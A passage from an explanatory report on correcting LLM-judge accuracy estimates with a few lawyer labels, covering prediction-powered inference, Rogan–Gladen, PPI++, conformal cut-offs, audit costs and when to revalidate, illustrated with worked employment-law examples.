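The lawyers' labels can also improve the automatic scores themselves. Suppose the developer moves on to employment law, where errors are more common. A judge model marks each of 15,000 accepted answers right or wrong, and lawyers label a random 300 of them. Prediction-powered inference uses the labelled answers to measure how far off the judge is on average, and subtracts that from the judge's average on the unlabelled answers:

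corrected accuracy = (judge's average on unlabelled answers) − (average of judge's verdict minus lawyers' verdict on labelled answers)

with each verdict counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Say the judge passes 90% of the unlabelled answers and 92% of the labelled ones, while the lawyers find that 85% of the labelled ones are right. The judge is seven points too generous, so the corrected accuracy is 90% − 7% = 83%.

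The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the lawyers disagree. Suppose the judge passes 27 answers that the lawyers call wrong and fails six that they call right. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) then gives a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the 300 labels alone. The 14,700 automatic verdicts add only about as much precision as 60 extra human labels would, because this judge passes 60% of wrong answers.

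An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers separately:

corrected accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of unlabelled answers that the judge passes, q₁ is the share of right answers that it passes, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. In the example, q₁ is 0.976 and q₀ is 0.40, which gives about 80%. When the judge is poor, the denominator is small, which magnifies every error. The standard error here is about four points, twice that of prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise in large samples.

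A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's scores less weight when they agree poorly with the labels. Its inventors said that it always improves on using labels alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples. With few labels, the method can give the judge the wrong weight. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between automatic and true scores is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.06 for 300. The judge in the example has a correlation of about 0.5 with the lawyers, well above both values, but the threshold is somewhat different for right-or-wrong labels.

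These methods assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored. If the lawyers label only the easy ones, the correction will be too small. After a stratified audit, the developer has to correct the score within each topic and then take a weighted average of the results. Correcting each topic separately also reveals topics with low accuracy. If the judge passes 94% of the unlabelled answers about deadlines and 14 of the 15 labelled ones, but the lawyers find all 15 wrong, the corrected accuracy for deadlines is about 1%.

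### Setting a cut-off with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference estimates a dataset's accuracy, while conformal filtering uses labels to decide which items to keep. *ACS* (2025) explains that one form, conformal selection, holds the expected share of bad items among those selected below a chosen level if the labelled and unlabelled items are exchangeable. This means that the order of the items carries no information, as when someone picks the labelled ones at random.

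Suppose lawyers label n answers drawn at random from the whole pool, leaving m unlabelled. For any cut-off s, let W(s) be the number of labelled answers at or above s that are wrong, and A(s) the number of unlabelled answers at or above s. A simple version of the method estimates the wrong share as

m × (W(s) + 1) / ((n + 1) × A(s))

and uses the lowest cut-off at which this is within the target. With 399 labels and 20,000 unlabelled employment-law answers, the result might be:

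| Cut-off | Wrong labelled answers above it | Unlabelled answers above it | Estimated wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 47 | 15,000 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 19 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.97 | 5 | 6,000 | 5% |

For a target of 5%, the developer would use a cut-off of 0.97 and keep 6,000 answers. A better scorer would let the developer keep more. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) applies a method of this kind to model-written labels and reports that the method kept the share of wrong labels below the target while accepting many correct ones.

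The guarantee applies to the accepted answers as a whole, so it can hold even if every answer in one slice is wrong. If 200 wrong deadline answers all score above 0.97, they make up 3.3% of the accepted answers, within the 5% allowance.

*Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by letting the cut-off vary with the item. In one experiment, a model added sentences to 853 descriptions of patients' symptoms. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored all the resulting text, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 500 of the additions, from 100 descriptions, to calibrate the cut-offs. Across this and two other text tasks, training on the filtered text improved results by up to three points over training with no synthetic text.

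In an experiment with images, the adaptive cut-off raised a classifier's accuracy from 78.6% to 82.3%, while a single conformal cut-off for all images lowered it to 76.3%. An adaptive cut-off could in principle be stricter for deadline questions, but only if the labelled sample includes enough of them.

In the symptom experiment, the reference for "good" text was another Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The guarantee therefore covers only agreement with that model, and any mistake the two models share could pass the filter. Wrong human labels are also a problem. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) points out that errors in the calibration labels undermine the exchangeability that the guarantee depends on.

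The developer should set aside some of the audited answers, as Awuni and colleagues did with their prompts, and check the final filter on those, because the labels used to set a cut-off cannot also confirm that it works.

### What each step costs

Lawyers' time is likely to be the largest expense in the tenancy example. If each answer takes ten minutes to check, the costs are roughly as follows:

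| Step | Size | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Item audit | 300 accepted and 150 rejected answers, two lawyers each | 150 hours of lawyers' time |
| Planted errors | 100 verified questions, three answers each | 17 hours, plus 300 verdicts per scorer |
| Crossed design | Eight generators, eight scorers, 200 wrong answers from each generator | 12,800 verdicts |
| Training test | Five selections, five runs each | 25 training runs |
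| Conformal filter | 399 random answers, one lawyer each | 67 hours |

Automatic verdicts add little to these costs. *SynAE* needed 450 of them to check the 225 tourist conversations, and estimates that a full evaluation of one dataset with GPT-5.4-mini would cost less than $5. The crossed design also needs answers that are known to be wrong. These are easy to produce for deadlines because a short program can calculate the right date. For open legal questions, lawyers would have to check all 1,600 answers.

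Testing with planted errors is a sensible first step. If the scorer accepts 92% of answers with a known misconception, the developer can replace the scorer before paying for an audit or training runs. The crossed design is mainly useful for choosing among scorers, so a developer with only one could skip it.

### When to repeat the study

A new scorer is the easiest change to validate because it can rate the answers that lawyers have already labelled. A new generator usually requires new labels, since it may make different mistakes and the scorer may be better or worse at detecting them.

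Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* how misleading old labels can be. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler had a judge model mark both models' answers, then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction using the same estimate of the judge's accuracy for both. The corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). The judge distinguished Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones moderately well, but its performance on Gemma's was close to chance. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

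On mathematics questions, the judge's accuracy did not differ clearly between the two models, but the shared correction turned a near tie into a significant lead for Qwen. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model before deciding whether the labels can be shared.

A score also needs a new study when it is used on a new subject. Ryan and colleagues' AutoMetrics, run with GPT-4o-mini, built metrics whose rank correlation with human ratings was 0.33 for product descriptions but −0.03 for travel plans. With a different model, the correlation for travel plans was 0.37, so the result depends on the combination of subject and model. Conformal guarantees have the same limit. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), which tests whether a model generated a chest X-ray, notes that its guarantee doesn't extend to images from other clinical collections.

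A change to the prompts or the cut-off may require repeating only part of the study. The full set of planted errors can be rerun, and the lawyers can check 15 new answers in each topic the change affects. But if the student becomes the next generator, the generator changes with every round of training, and labels from the first round may no longer show what the scorer misses.
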